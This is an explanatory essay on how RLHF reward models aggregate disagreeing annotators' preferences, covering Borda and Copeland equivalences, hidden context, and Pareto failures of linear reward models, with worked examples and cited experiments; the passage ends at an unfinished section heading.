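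On some anti-realist views, people's value judgements do have the same target. *Constructivists* hold that moral truths are whatever people would accept after reasoning in the right way, and some of them think that everyone who reasoned that way would accept the same principles. There would then be a common answer that depends on human reasoning but not on the votes people cast today, which is all the independence the statistical approach requires. It is uncertain whether people would converge, and the methods for telling errors from differences in values can give partial evidence at best.

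### Being right and having the right to decide

Suppose eating meat is wrong, and an AI company somehow finds this out and trains its chatbot to refuse all requests for recipes with meat. Many users would still have a reasonable complaint, even though the company is right. When a hospital overrules a doctor about a dosage, it can show the doctor the clinical trial behind its decision. The company has no comparable evidence to show its users, who could examine the question carefully and still reasonably disagree.

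In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?* They argue that two popular goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. They also think the usual justifications for these goals are of the wrong kind, because they do not address the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They propose that AI systems should follow principles that result from a fair process.

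Fairness can matter even when everyone agrees on who deserves what. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, presents fairness as respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Suppose everyone knows that *a* has a somewhat stronger claim to the kidney than *b*. A rule that aims only to identify the strongest claim gives *a* the kidney every time. A lottery weighted towards *a* would also give *b* a chance, so the kidney would sometimes go to the person with the weaker claim. Some people will find that hard to defend when a life is at stake, but an estimate of whose claim is stronger cannot settle that disagreement.

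Anyone who appeals to fairness also takes a moral position, because they have to exclude some objections as unreasonable, such as a persecutor's complaint that a chatbot refuses to help with persecution. A realist can also accept everything Gabriel and Keeling say about fairness and regard it as part of the moral truth.

Collecting votes also does not make a process fair. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles. They argue that none of the three gives a controversial output sufficient epistemic justification or political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree about morality. A company that hires annotators without testing their moral judgement or asking the public to choose them has little basis for claiming either.

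### Preferences as evidence about standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumption behind all of this, that we should be combining preferences in the first place. They point out that annotators in RLHF usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for themselves. These are judgements about how good it is as a response, and someone can make them without wanting it, just as they can recognise a good wedding speech without wanting one. On this view, the annotators' comparisons are evidence about a standard that the AI system should follow.

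An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues shows what can go wrong if developers lose track of what they asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Even if they are right about what they would enjoy, the company still wouldn't know whether it should offer the service. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, on the principle that people should be able to reject arrangements that ignore their reasonable claims.

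Another example is the labelling of harmful text. If most annotators fail to notice certain antisemitic tropes, a majority vote will classify harmful text as harmless. Developers could instead rely on the annotators whom such text most affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two possible reasons for this: these annotators have a stronger claim to protection, and they tend to know more about the harm. Evidence that these annotators misjudge a particular kind of text is a reason to give them less weight if developers are relying on their knowledge, but not if developers are relying on their claim to protection.

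This suggests a division of labour in which people negotiate the standards an AI system should follow in its particular role, and annotators then estimate whether a response meets them. The annotators' task can have a ground truth even if no moral facts exist, just as there is a fact about whether a chess move is legal although people invented the rules. The two tasks are easiest to separate when the standard is specific. Annotators applying "Do not reveal a user's address" have little to disagree about except the facts, whereas "Do not cause harm" brings back much of the original disagreement because annotators with different values will apply the word "harm" differently.

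People may also fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome, and that people who disagree can often use separate AI systems, provided the systems do little harm to others. Where there is no actual agreement, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. But what people would agree on doesn't depend on how anyone votes today, so a developer who follows this advice is again estimating something, and has no easy way to check the estimate.

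### From metaethics to a method

The dispute between realists and anti-realists therefore settles less about the choice of method than one might expect. In *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson compares epistemic solutions to moral disagreement, which treat it as evidence about the truth, with political ones. She argues that people can defend either kind on metaethical grounds, and that anyone building an AI system to make moral decisions must judge which kind is less morally risky.

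Accepting or rejecting realism does not by itself determine whether value judgements can be treated as estimates. A realist with no evidence that the ethics committee's members are reliable should treat their 3 to 2 vote as weak evidence at most that patient a should get the kidney. An anti-realist with good reason to think that all five members would agree after a longer discussion can treat their present votes as noisy evidence of what they would conclude. Both would still need to ask whether the patients, and not just the committee, could accept being subject to the result.

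## What does a fitted reward model compute when people disagree?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators share one set of scores. If they do, developers will recover those scores given enough comparisons. When annotators want different things, the fitting procedure still returns a number for every response, even though there are no shared scores to recover. Under ideal conditions, those numbers rank the responses exactly as the Borda rule would. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

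### Why the scores follow Borda

The ideal conditions are that annotators supply unlimited comparisons, that they compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and that developers can give each response any score without affecting the others. (A real reward model is a single neural network, so changing one score usually changes others too, and this can break the guarantee.)

Let P(y over z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The model predicts that an annotator prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). The proof below follows Halpern and colleagues.

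1. **The loss.** Developers choose the scores that minimise the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to an annotator's actual choice. Each pair y, z contributes −P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).
2. **Its derivative.** The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and the two shares add up to 1. Raising r(y) slightly therefore changes the pair's contribution at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z), which is y's predicted share of wins against z minus its actual share.
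3. **The minimum.** At the best scores, these differences sum to zero over all of y's opponents. The sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) therefore equals the sum of P(y over z), which is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators.
4. **The monotone function.** Add one half to both sums, as if y had also tied with itself. The sum of predicted wins is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

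The proof does not assume that annotators share one set of scores. It does require the best scores to be finite, which is not always true. For instance, if one response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit. A small penalty on large scores keeps the best scores finite, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

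The equality in step 3 is much older than RLHF. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 in a paper on calculating tournament results. If all players meet equally often, ratings fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula rank them by number of wins. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the formula correctly described the players. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the general theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the theorem for RLHF.

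### The five residents' scores

The scores fitted to the residents' ballots are 0 for the pitch, 0.31 for the garden and −1.24 for the dog run. They imply the following predictions.

| Pair | Residents who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch over garden | 60% | 42% |
| Pitch over dog run | 60% | 78% |
| Garden over dog run | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals match the ballots, as step 3 requires. The pitch's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, and the garden's add up to 140 (40 + 100 on the ballots, 58 + 82 in the model).

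The model ranks the garden first because it uses results against the dog run to compare the garden with the pitch. The garden beats the dog run 5 to 0, while the pitch beats it only 3 to 2. If all five residents' choices were noisy readings of the same scores, this would be good indirect evidence that the garden's score is higher, and it could reasonably outweigh the garden's 3 to 2 loss to the pitch. But the residents' views of the dog run are no evidence of how many of them prefer the garden to the pitch, and the direct comparison already shows that only two do.

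More data of the same kind would not correct the model. If a million residents voted in the same proportions, the recorded share who prefer the pitch to the garden would still be 60%, and the model would still predict 42%. A larger sample reduces the random error in the fitted scores, but the gap would remain because no set of scores produces these percentages.

The scores also misrepresent a Condorcet cycle. If three annotators submit the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, all three Borda scores are equal, so the fitted scores are too. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one.

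### Which comparisons the annotators make

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a Condorcet cycle to show that the fitted scores also depend on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose annotators prefer a to b and b to c, each by two to one, but developers never ask them to compare a and c. The model then ranks the responses a, b, c. If the missing pair were a and b instead, it would rank them b, c, a. The developers' choice of questions would determine which response ranks first, even with unlimited answers to those questions.

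Less extreme differences in sampling also matter. If developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from one pool, the theorem still holds, but with a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often it appears. In the park example, when the pitch and the garden appear equally often, the garden comes first only if the dog run makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Below that, the garden's unanimous win over the dog run counts for too little to offset its loss to the pitch.

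For a chatbot, the pool usually consists of responses that a language model wrote. If the model often writes one kind of poor response, the ranking of the good responses depends more on how they compare with that kind. Near-duplicates can shift the ranking in a similar way. If different responses face different sets of opponents, step 3 still holds for each response with its own mix, but step 4 fails because f is no longer the same function for all of them. The fitted ranking then might not match any single Borda count.

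### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A response a has value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the model must score a alone. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity and instructions, the day of the week, and random lapses of attention. The definition covers both the doctors' errors and the residents' differences in taste.

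Their main example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most customers and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

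Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and prefer the response that doesn't mention the grant. If each of them loses 1 unit of benefit when the response mentions it, and each low-income student gains 10, then mentioning it benefits the average customer by 1.2 units. But the fitted score is higher for the response without it, by the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. The comparisons record only which response each customer preferred, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

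Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their average value if individual departures from that average are independent between responses and follow the same distribution for every response, with some mild restrictions on its shape. These conditions are plausible for lapses of attention. They are less plausible for differences in values, because a customer who wants one response to mention the grant probably wants others to mention it too, and because some responses divide people much more than others.

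### A distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version returns an average μ and a spread σ for each response, and predicts that a beats b with probability Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement in the data, so it need not shrink as the data grow. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

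For the park, the version with averages and spreads can match all three of the residents' percentages as closely as we like. It gives the pitch a slightly higher average than the other two options and a very wide spread, and gives the garden and dog run almost no spread. This fits the ballots, which always rank the pitch either first or last. But it leaves open which option should win. The pitch has the highest average, while the garden is far ahead if we compare the options by how badly they might turn out. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the people who would be most disappointed.

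Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a model could infer which standard applied. To make the standard hidden context, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fitted reward models to the data and gave them *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. Each came with one safe and one harmful response.

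| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model compares responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions, so it penalises a response that does well by one standard and badly by the other. All of the improvement comes from this rule. Without it, the ten-score version preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward model's preferences and did not train a chatbot on them.

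They also measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the version with averages and spreads, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The share fell on the mixture, as it should, but the number is hard to interpret by itself because the ten-score version gave 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone. Developers also can't tell from a low value whether annotators have different standards or are just careless.

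A later proposal, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), treats the preferences of disagreeing groups as separate objectives. It looks for AI behaviour that can't be improved for one group without making it worse for another. Many behaviours usually meet this condition, so it narrows the options but doesn't pick out a single one.

### When developers keep only the majority's choice

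Developers sometimes ask several annotators about each pair, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise, a practice that Halpern and colleagues report in many prominent systems. Discarding the minority's choices changes the voting rule. When the data show only which option won each pair, every P(y over z) is 1 or 0, apart from ties, so adding them up gives the number of majority contests that y wins, which is its Copeland score. In the park example, the pitch therefore now comes first.

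A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore reverse the result. It makes the model rank a Condorcet winner first, but it also discards the size of each majority, which is informative even when there is a ground truth. For example, a doctor would learn more from a 99 to 1 vote of competent colleagues than from a 51 to 49 vote.

This distinction helps reconcile some apparently conflicting claims about RLHF. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes methods that train reward models as akin to computing Copeland winners. That is right for majority labels, but the result is Borda if developers record each annotator's choice separately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single person judges each comparison.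 With one label per pair, Borda and Copeland agree because every recorded comparison has an outright winner, but the "majority" for each pair is then just one person's choice.

Suppose a randomly chosen resident judges each of the three pairs in the park example, with a separate draw for each pair. The garden wins both its contests 40% of the time, the pitch wins both of its 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The labels are then a poor guide to what most residents prefer.

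Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating prediction from aggregation. Developers could fit a model that predicts the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, without requiring those shares to come from scores, and then apply Borda, Copeland or another rule to the predictions. They could change the rule later without refitting the model. Some rules cannot be applied this way, because pairwise comparisons do not determine how many annotators rank each response first. Suppose two annotators rank three responses. Every pair splits evenly if their rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b, and also if they are a, b, c and c, b, a. Under plurality, however, a loses in the first case and ties for first in the second.

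### A preference for broadly acceptable answers

A response can score well under Borda by beating many others, even if it is nobody's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses five ballots with the same pattern as the residents', but ranking colours instead of uses for the park, and finds it counterintuitive that RLHF would lean towards the colour most people rank second. But a chatbot often gives similar answers to millions of people, so an answer that few of them strongly dislike has some merit. If 60% of users want blunt criticism of their writing and the rest find it crushing, frank but gentle criticism may well be the best default.

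The same tendency can make responses bland. Suppose annotators rank 100 poems, and half of them put one poem first while the other half put it last. That poem beats half of the others on average. A poem that everyone ranks 45th beats 55 of the other 99, so it gets a higher score even though nobody much admires it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a similar situation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued a response at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value was still its own number. The fitted scores closely followed Borda and departed from the average values. Under Borda, the response at 1, which has the highest average value, ties with the response at 0.45, whose value everyone agrees on.

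Borda can rank a broadly acceptable response first even when it loses on both standards usually set against Borda, average value and pairwise majority. In another of their examples, response a has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and c has a value of 2 for everyone. Response a has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Borda still ranks b first because b beats c by 90 to 10.

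Whether this is a fault depends on whose strong preferences Borda discounts. Each annotator contributes only the share of responses they rank below a given one, so an extreme preference counts for little more than a mild one. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with intense and harmful preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such groups could be dangerous. Borda also gives minorities no special protection, and with only two responses it is the same as majority rule.

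### From the scores to the chatbot

Under ideal conditions, RLHF makes each response's final probability proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the training. It multiplies the probabilities of responses with higher Borda scores by larger factors. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the same result under the same conditions.

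Suppose a chatbot advising the council initially recommends each of the three uses for the park equally often.

| Recommendation | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 33% | 38% | 18% | 5% |
| Garden | 33% | 51% | 82% | 95% |
| Dog run | 33% | 11% | under 1% | under 1% |

When β is 10, the chatbot almost never recommends the option that 60% of residents prefer to each of the others, even though that option scores only 0.31 below the garden.

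The chatbot's recommendations after training also depend on its original behaviour. If it had started by recommending the pitch 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise the pitch to about 92% and the garden to about 7%. The garden's probability grows by a larger factor because its Borda score is higher, but the pitch is still by far the most common recommendation. Developers therefore cannot infer the reward model's ranking directly from the chatbot's most frequent answers.

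In the college example, the score gap of 1.39 comes from an 80 to 20 split. If the chatbot initially mentioned the Pell Grant in half of its responses, training with β = 5 would reduce that to about one in a thousand, even though a fifth of the customers want to hear about it.

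## Can a trained reward model contradict a unanimous judgement?

A Bradley-Terry model fit to complete data respects every unanimous preference if it can give each response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the responses, which limits the combinations of scores they can assign. Ge and colleagues showed that this restriction is enough to break Pareto optimality, meaning that the model that best fits the annotators' comparisons can score one response above another that every annotator prefers.

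### Scores built from features

A language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, its *features*. A simple reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If a response has features x₁, …, x_d and the weights are θ₁, …, θ_d, its score is

r = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

Ge and colleagues hold the features fixed and ask how to choose the weights. They call this setting *linear social choice*.

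A linear reward model can produce only a few of the possible rankings. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest, a negative weight does the reverse, and no weight produces any of the other four rankings. With two features, ten responses have at most 90 possible rankings out of more than 3.6 million. For each of the 45 pairs of responses, a straight line separates the weights that favour one response from those that favour the other, and 45 lines through one point cut the plane into at most 90 regions. A ranking is *feasible* if some choice of weights produces it without ties.

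Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking is feasible, as if each voter had personal weights. They leave Pareto optimality unchanged, but require pairwise majority consistency only when some weights produce the ranking that agrees with every majority. Such weights may not exist, even when every voter's ranking is feasible.

Under these assumptions, a reward model can always respect unanimous preferences, since it could copy any one voter's ranking. The standard way of fitting weights can still fail to do so. For each voter and each pair of responses, let t be the score of the response the voter rejected minus the score of the one the voter preferred. The standard method chooses the weights that minimize the sum of a loss ℓ(t) over all voters and pairs. The Bradley-Terry model uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)).

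The theorem covers any loss that can fall below ℓ(0), its value at a tie, and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. Convex means that each equal step up in t adds at least as much to the loss as the step before. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions, as do most of the losses developers might use instead. For every such loss, there are ballots on which the fitted ranking violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

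### One annotator and a limit on the weights

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example that shows the cause of the problem. It has three responses, a limit on how large the weights can be, and only one annotator, so every preference is unanimous.

Suppose the two features are how detailed and how warm a response is, both measured relative to response b. The annotator cares twice as much about warmth as about detail.

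| Response | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's own score (weights 0.5 and 1) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator ranks the responses a, c, b. If the weights could be any size, the fit would recover that ranking, because multiplying the annotator's weights by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But if the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the weights are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for warmth, which puts b above c.

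To rank c above b, the model would have to give warmth more weight than detail. But response a wins two of the three comparisons on detail, and even equal weights of 0.71 would cut its lead over each of the others from about 1 to 0.71. That would worsen the model's fit to those two comparisons far more than it could improve the fit to the third, because b and c are so similar that their scores hardly differ under any permitted weights.

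Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget. Comparisons between very different responses, or in a direction that comes up often, have more influence on how it is allocated during fitting.

### Three annotators and no limit

With several annotators, disagreement keeps the weights small, so nobody has to impose a limit on them. If two people disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two scores fits one of their judgements very badly.

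Ge and colleagues' proof uses six responses. Three of them, a, b and c, are far apart, and each has a near-copy. In a version with three voters, two each have weights of 1 and 3 for the two features, and the third has weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Place on two ballots | Place on the third ballot | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1st | 6th | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2nd | 5th | 0.89 |
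| b | (1, 1) | 3rd | 4th | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4th | 3rd | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5th | 1st | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6th | 2nd | 0 |

All three voters prefer c′ to c, but the Bradley-Terry fit scores c higher. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters share a feasible ranking and the fit returns a different one.

The first two voters prefer c′ because it has more of the second feature, and the third prefers it because it has less of the first. On the other 14 pairs the voters split two to one, and the first feature alone accounts for those splits well. The fit therefore gives the first feature a weight of 0.42 and the second only 0.09. With these weights, having less of the first feature lowers the reward of c′, and having more of the second raises it only a little.

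Averaging the voters' weights would have avoided this. Each voter's weights score c′ above c, so any average that gives every voter a positive share does too. But the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't average weights, and the weights it returns in this case don't equal any such average.

Whether the result is a mistake depends on whether the voters are judging the same quality or expressing different wants. Suppose they are doctors, and the quality of a treatment really is a weighted sum of its features. Then the 14 other pairs are evidence about the weights, and three doctors who agree about two nearly identical treatments could easily all be wrong. Under the fitted model, all three would prefer c′ about 12% of the time. If 300 doctors voted in the same proportions, the fitted scores would be the same, but under the model a unanimous vote for c′ would be practically impossible, so the hospital should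 conclude that the model is wrong. If the voters are residents who want different things, the other pairs give no reason to overrule them on this one.

Nasipuri and colleagues report that the original proof uses an incorrect value for the weights and say that correcting it establishes the theorem, but they don't specify the value. One incorrect value is the pair of weights (1, 1) that Ge and colleagues assign to the larger group, which puts c above c′ and so doesn't produce that group's ballot. A large enough weight on the second feature fixes this, so the first two voters in the table have weights of 1 and 3.

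The proof for other losses follows the same plan. When the near-copies are very close to the originals, almost all of the loss comes from the three distant responses and their copies, so those comparisons determine the weights. One can then choose the split between the two groups and the position of c′ so that everyone prefers c′ but the fitted weights favour c. Hollender and Kraiczy show that four responses are enough for a violation. With three responses that don't lie on one line, two features can produce any scores, so a Bradley-Terry fit to complete data respects Pareto optimality whenever best-fitting scores exist.

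### Counting only majorities

Ge and colleagues show that keeping only the majority's choice for each pair helps satisfy one axiom, pairwise majority consistency. The fitted ranking satisfies it if the loss counts only disagreements with majorities and never decreases as those disagreements grow.

No linear rule that depends only on which response wins each majority contest is Pareto optimal, whether or not the rule uses a loss. Copeland also depends only on these winners, and it respects unanimous preferences when scores need not be linear, so linearity causes the conflict.

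The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Eight of them have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and zero on the rest. The ninth, m, has a value of one fifth on all four. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the weights, so it can't exceed four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight always scores the largest absolute weight, so no choice of weights can put m first.

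Ge and colleagues list several profiles in which five voters each rank a response m second, behind one of the other responses, and m wins a majority against every other response. The profiles have identical majorities but different first choices. A rule that depends only on the majorities must return the same ranking for all of them, and any feasible ranking puts some response above m. Whichever response that is, all five voters prefer m to it in at least one of the profiles, so the rule violates Pareto optimality on that profile.

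A linear reward model can never rank m strictly first, because it scores responses by a weighted sum of their features and m's features are an average of the other responses' features. This could matter for compromises. Suppose criticism that is frank but kind lies on a line between blunt criticism and gentle praise in the features. No linear reward model would rank it strictly first. When each response's score can instead be set freely, the Bradley-Terry fit tends to favour broadly acceptable responses like it.

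### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Ge and colleagues constructed a rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, that avoids both failures. It builds the collective ranking from the top down.

1. Find every pair on which all voters agree, and require the final ranking to agree too.
2. Calculate each response's Copeland score.
3. For first place, take the response with the highest Copeland score. Check whether any weights put it first while respecting the unanimous pairs. If none do, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
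4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until the ranking is complete.

The procedure can always finish, because each voter's ballot is feasible and respects every unanimous preference. In the six-response example, the Copeland ranking is the same as the first two voters' ranking. It is feasible, so the rule returns it, with c′ above c.

The rule satisfies four axioms: Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, monotonicity for winners, and *majority consistency*, which requires the rule to rank a response first if more than half the voters do.

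Each check in step 3 is a *linear program*, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers solve these efficiently, but the rule may need one for every remaining response at every position, so the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of responses. Six responses need at most 21 checks, while 2,000 could need about two million.

The rule needs only to know which option the majority prefers in each pair and which pairs are unanimous, so it doesn't require complete ballots. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples, or fitting weights to each annotator's choices and using the weights to infer a full ranking. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

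The rule lacks another desirable property, which Ge and colleagues call *separability*. This is the form of reinforcement that applies to rules that return a single ranking. A version of Kemeny that chooses the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements satisfies separability but violates Pareto optimality. Requiring it to respect unanimous pairs makes it fail separability.

Another limitation is that the rule's guarantees cover only the responses in the data, while a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has judged. Many different weights usually produce the same ranking of the responses in the data, but they can rank a new response differently.

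### More flexible models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether a more flexible model would help, while keeping the voters' own preferences linear. They allowed scores to depend on squares, products and higher powers of the features, up to any fixed limit. For a large class of losses that includes Bradley-Terry, both axioms can still fail with only two features and three voters. Their construction needs more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from four for a linear model to 14 for a cubic one. It uses enough responses to determine the whole model, then adds a near-copy that the model ranks incorrectly.

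Hollender and Kraiczy proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Pareto optimality can fail for any fixed number of units, two or more, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

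Changing the data works better. In a linear model, only the difference between two responses' features matters. Its direction determines which voters prefer which response, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the fit. In the one-annotator example, a differed from b seven times as much as c did. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, the fitted weights satisfy Pareto optimality. The only other requirements are that at least two voters have weights pointing in different directions and that the loss meets mild conditions, which Bradley-Terry satisfies. The guarantee covers every possible pair, including those not compared in the data.

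The proof starts with fitted weights that contradict a unanimous preference and shows that other weights fit better. The fitted weights can be shifted towards the direction that everyone prefers, and adjusted to keep the same overall size, in a way that brings them closer in direction to every voter's own weights. When the data are perfectly even, a voter's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and on the angle between them and the voter's weights. The shift therefore reduces every voter's loss, so the original weights cannot have been the best fit.

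Both conditions on the data matter. The abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for the ICLR machine-learning conference claimed that uniform coverage of the feature space restores the axiomatic guarantees. The revised paper is more cautious and includes a counterexample in which Pareto optimality fails when comparisons cover all directions evenly but differ in length. Hollender and Kraiczy completed the proof of this counterexample with the help of GPT-6.

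Perfectly even data does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Suppose two groups have different weights and one has 51% of the votes. The axiom requires the fitted weights to match that group's ranking of every pair, and to switch completely to the other group's rankings if 2% of voters change sides. Weights between those of the two groups may be better.

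Developers can make all comparisons equally long by rescaling the differences before fitting. Covering all directions is harder with hundreds of features and might require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

### Exceptions to the linear model

Leximax Copeland relies on every ballot being feasible, and even data rely on developers controlling the comparisons. Nasipuri and colleagues make neither assumption. They let each response depart from the linear score by its own amount, which they call *slack*:

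score = weighted sum of features + slack.

Their basic method solves a single linear program that chooses weights and slacks to minimize total slack, while requiring the preferred response to score higher by a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous pair. A solution always exists because slack can produce any ranking, and the resulting scores satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

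But a response that nobody has compared has no slack, so the chatbot's training has to rely on the weights alone, and the weights that need the least slack can be poor. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example of four responses with a single feature, whose values are −3, −2, −1 and 60. One voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. A negative weight needs the least slack but orders four of the six pairs wrongly, while any positive weight gets only two wrong. They therefore propose a second version that adds a penalty whenever the weighted sum alone falls short of the required margin.

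They tested both versions on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine dataset, which contains 2,710 elections. In each election, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic for deliberation. For each trial, the researchers drew 500 elections at random (2,000 statements) and used an existing language model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. They fitted one set of weights to all 500 elections and ignored the slack when counting errors.

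| Method | All pairs reversed | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The violation rate fell from 17.51% with Bradley-Terry to 1.39% with the penalised version, so the penalised version removed about nine in ten of the violations. Nasipuri and colleagues describe this as a 16.12% reduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points.

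The comparison favours the new method in some respects. The researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the results don't show how well the weights would rank new statements. The penalised version is also optimised almost directly for the quantity in the table, while Bradley-Terry is fitted to predict how the votes split. The researchers kept the Bradley-Terry weights between −1 and 1 and limited the search for the best weights to 100 steps, which may have made the Bradley-Terry fit worse.

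The advantage on unanimous pairs was also less consistent than the table suggests. In eight further tests with between 25 and 500 features, the penalised version always reversed fewer pairs overall, but Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs in five of the eight. A likely reason is that a 5 to 0 vote influences a Bradley-Terry fit more than a 3 to 2 vote does, whereas the slack method penalises an equal shortfall equally on any pair. A developer who cares mainly about unanimous judgements might therefore do better with Bradley-Terry.

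### How often would this happen?

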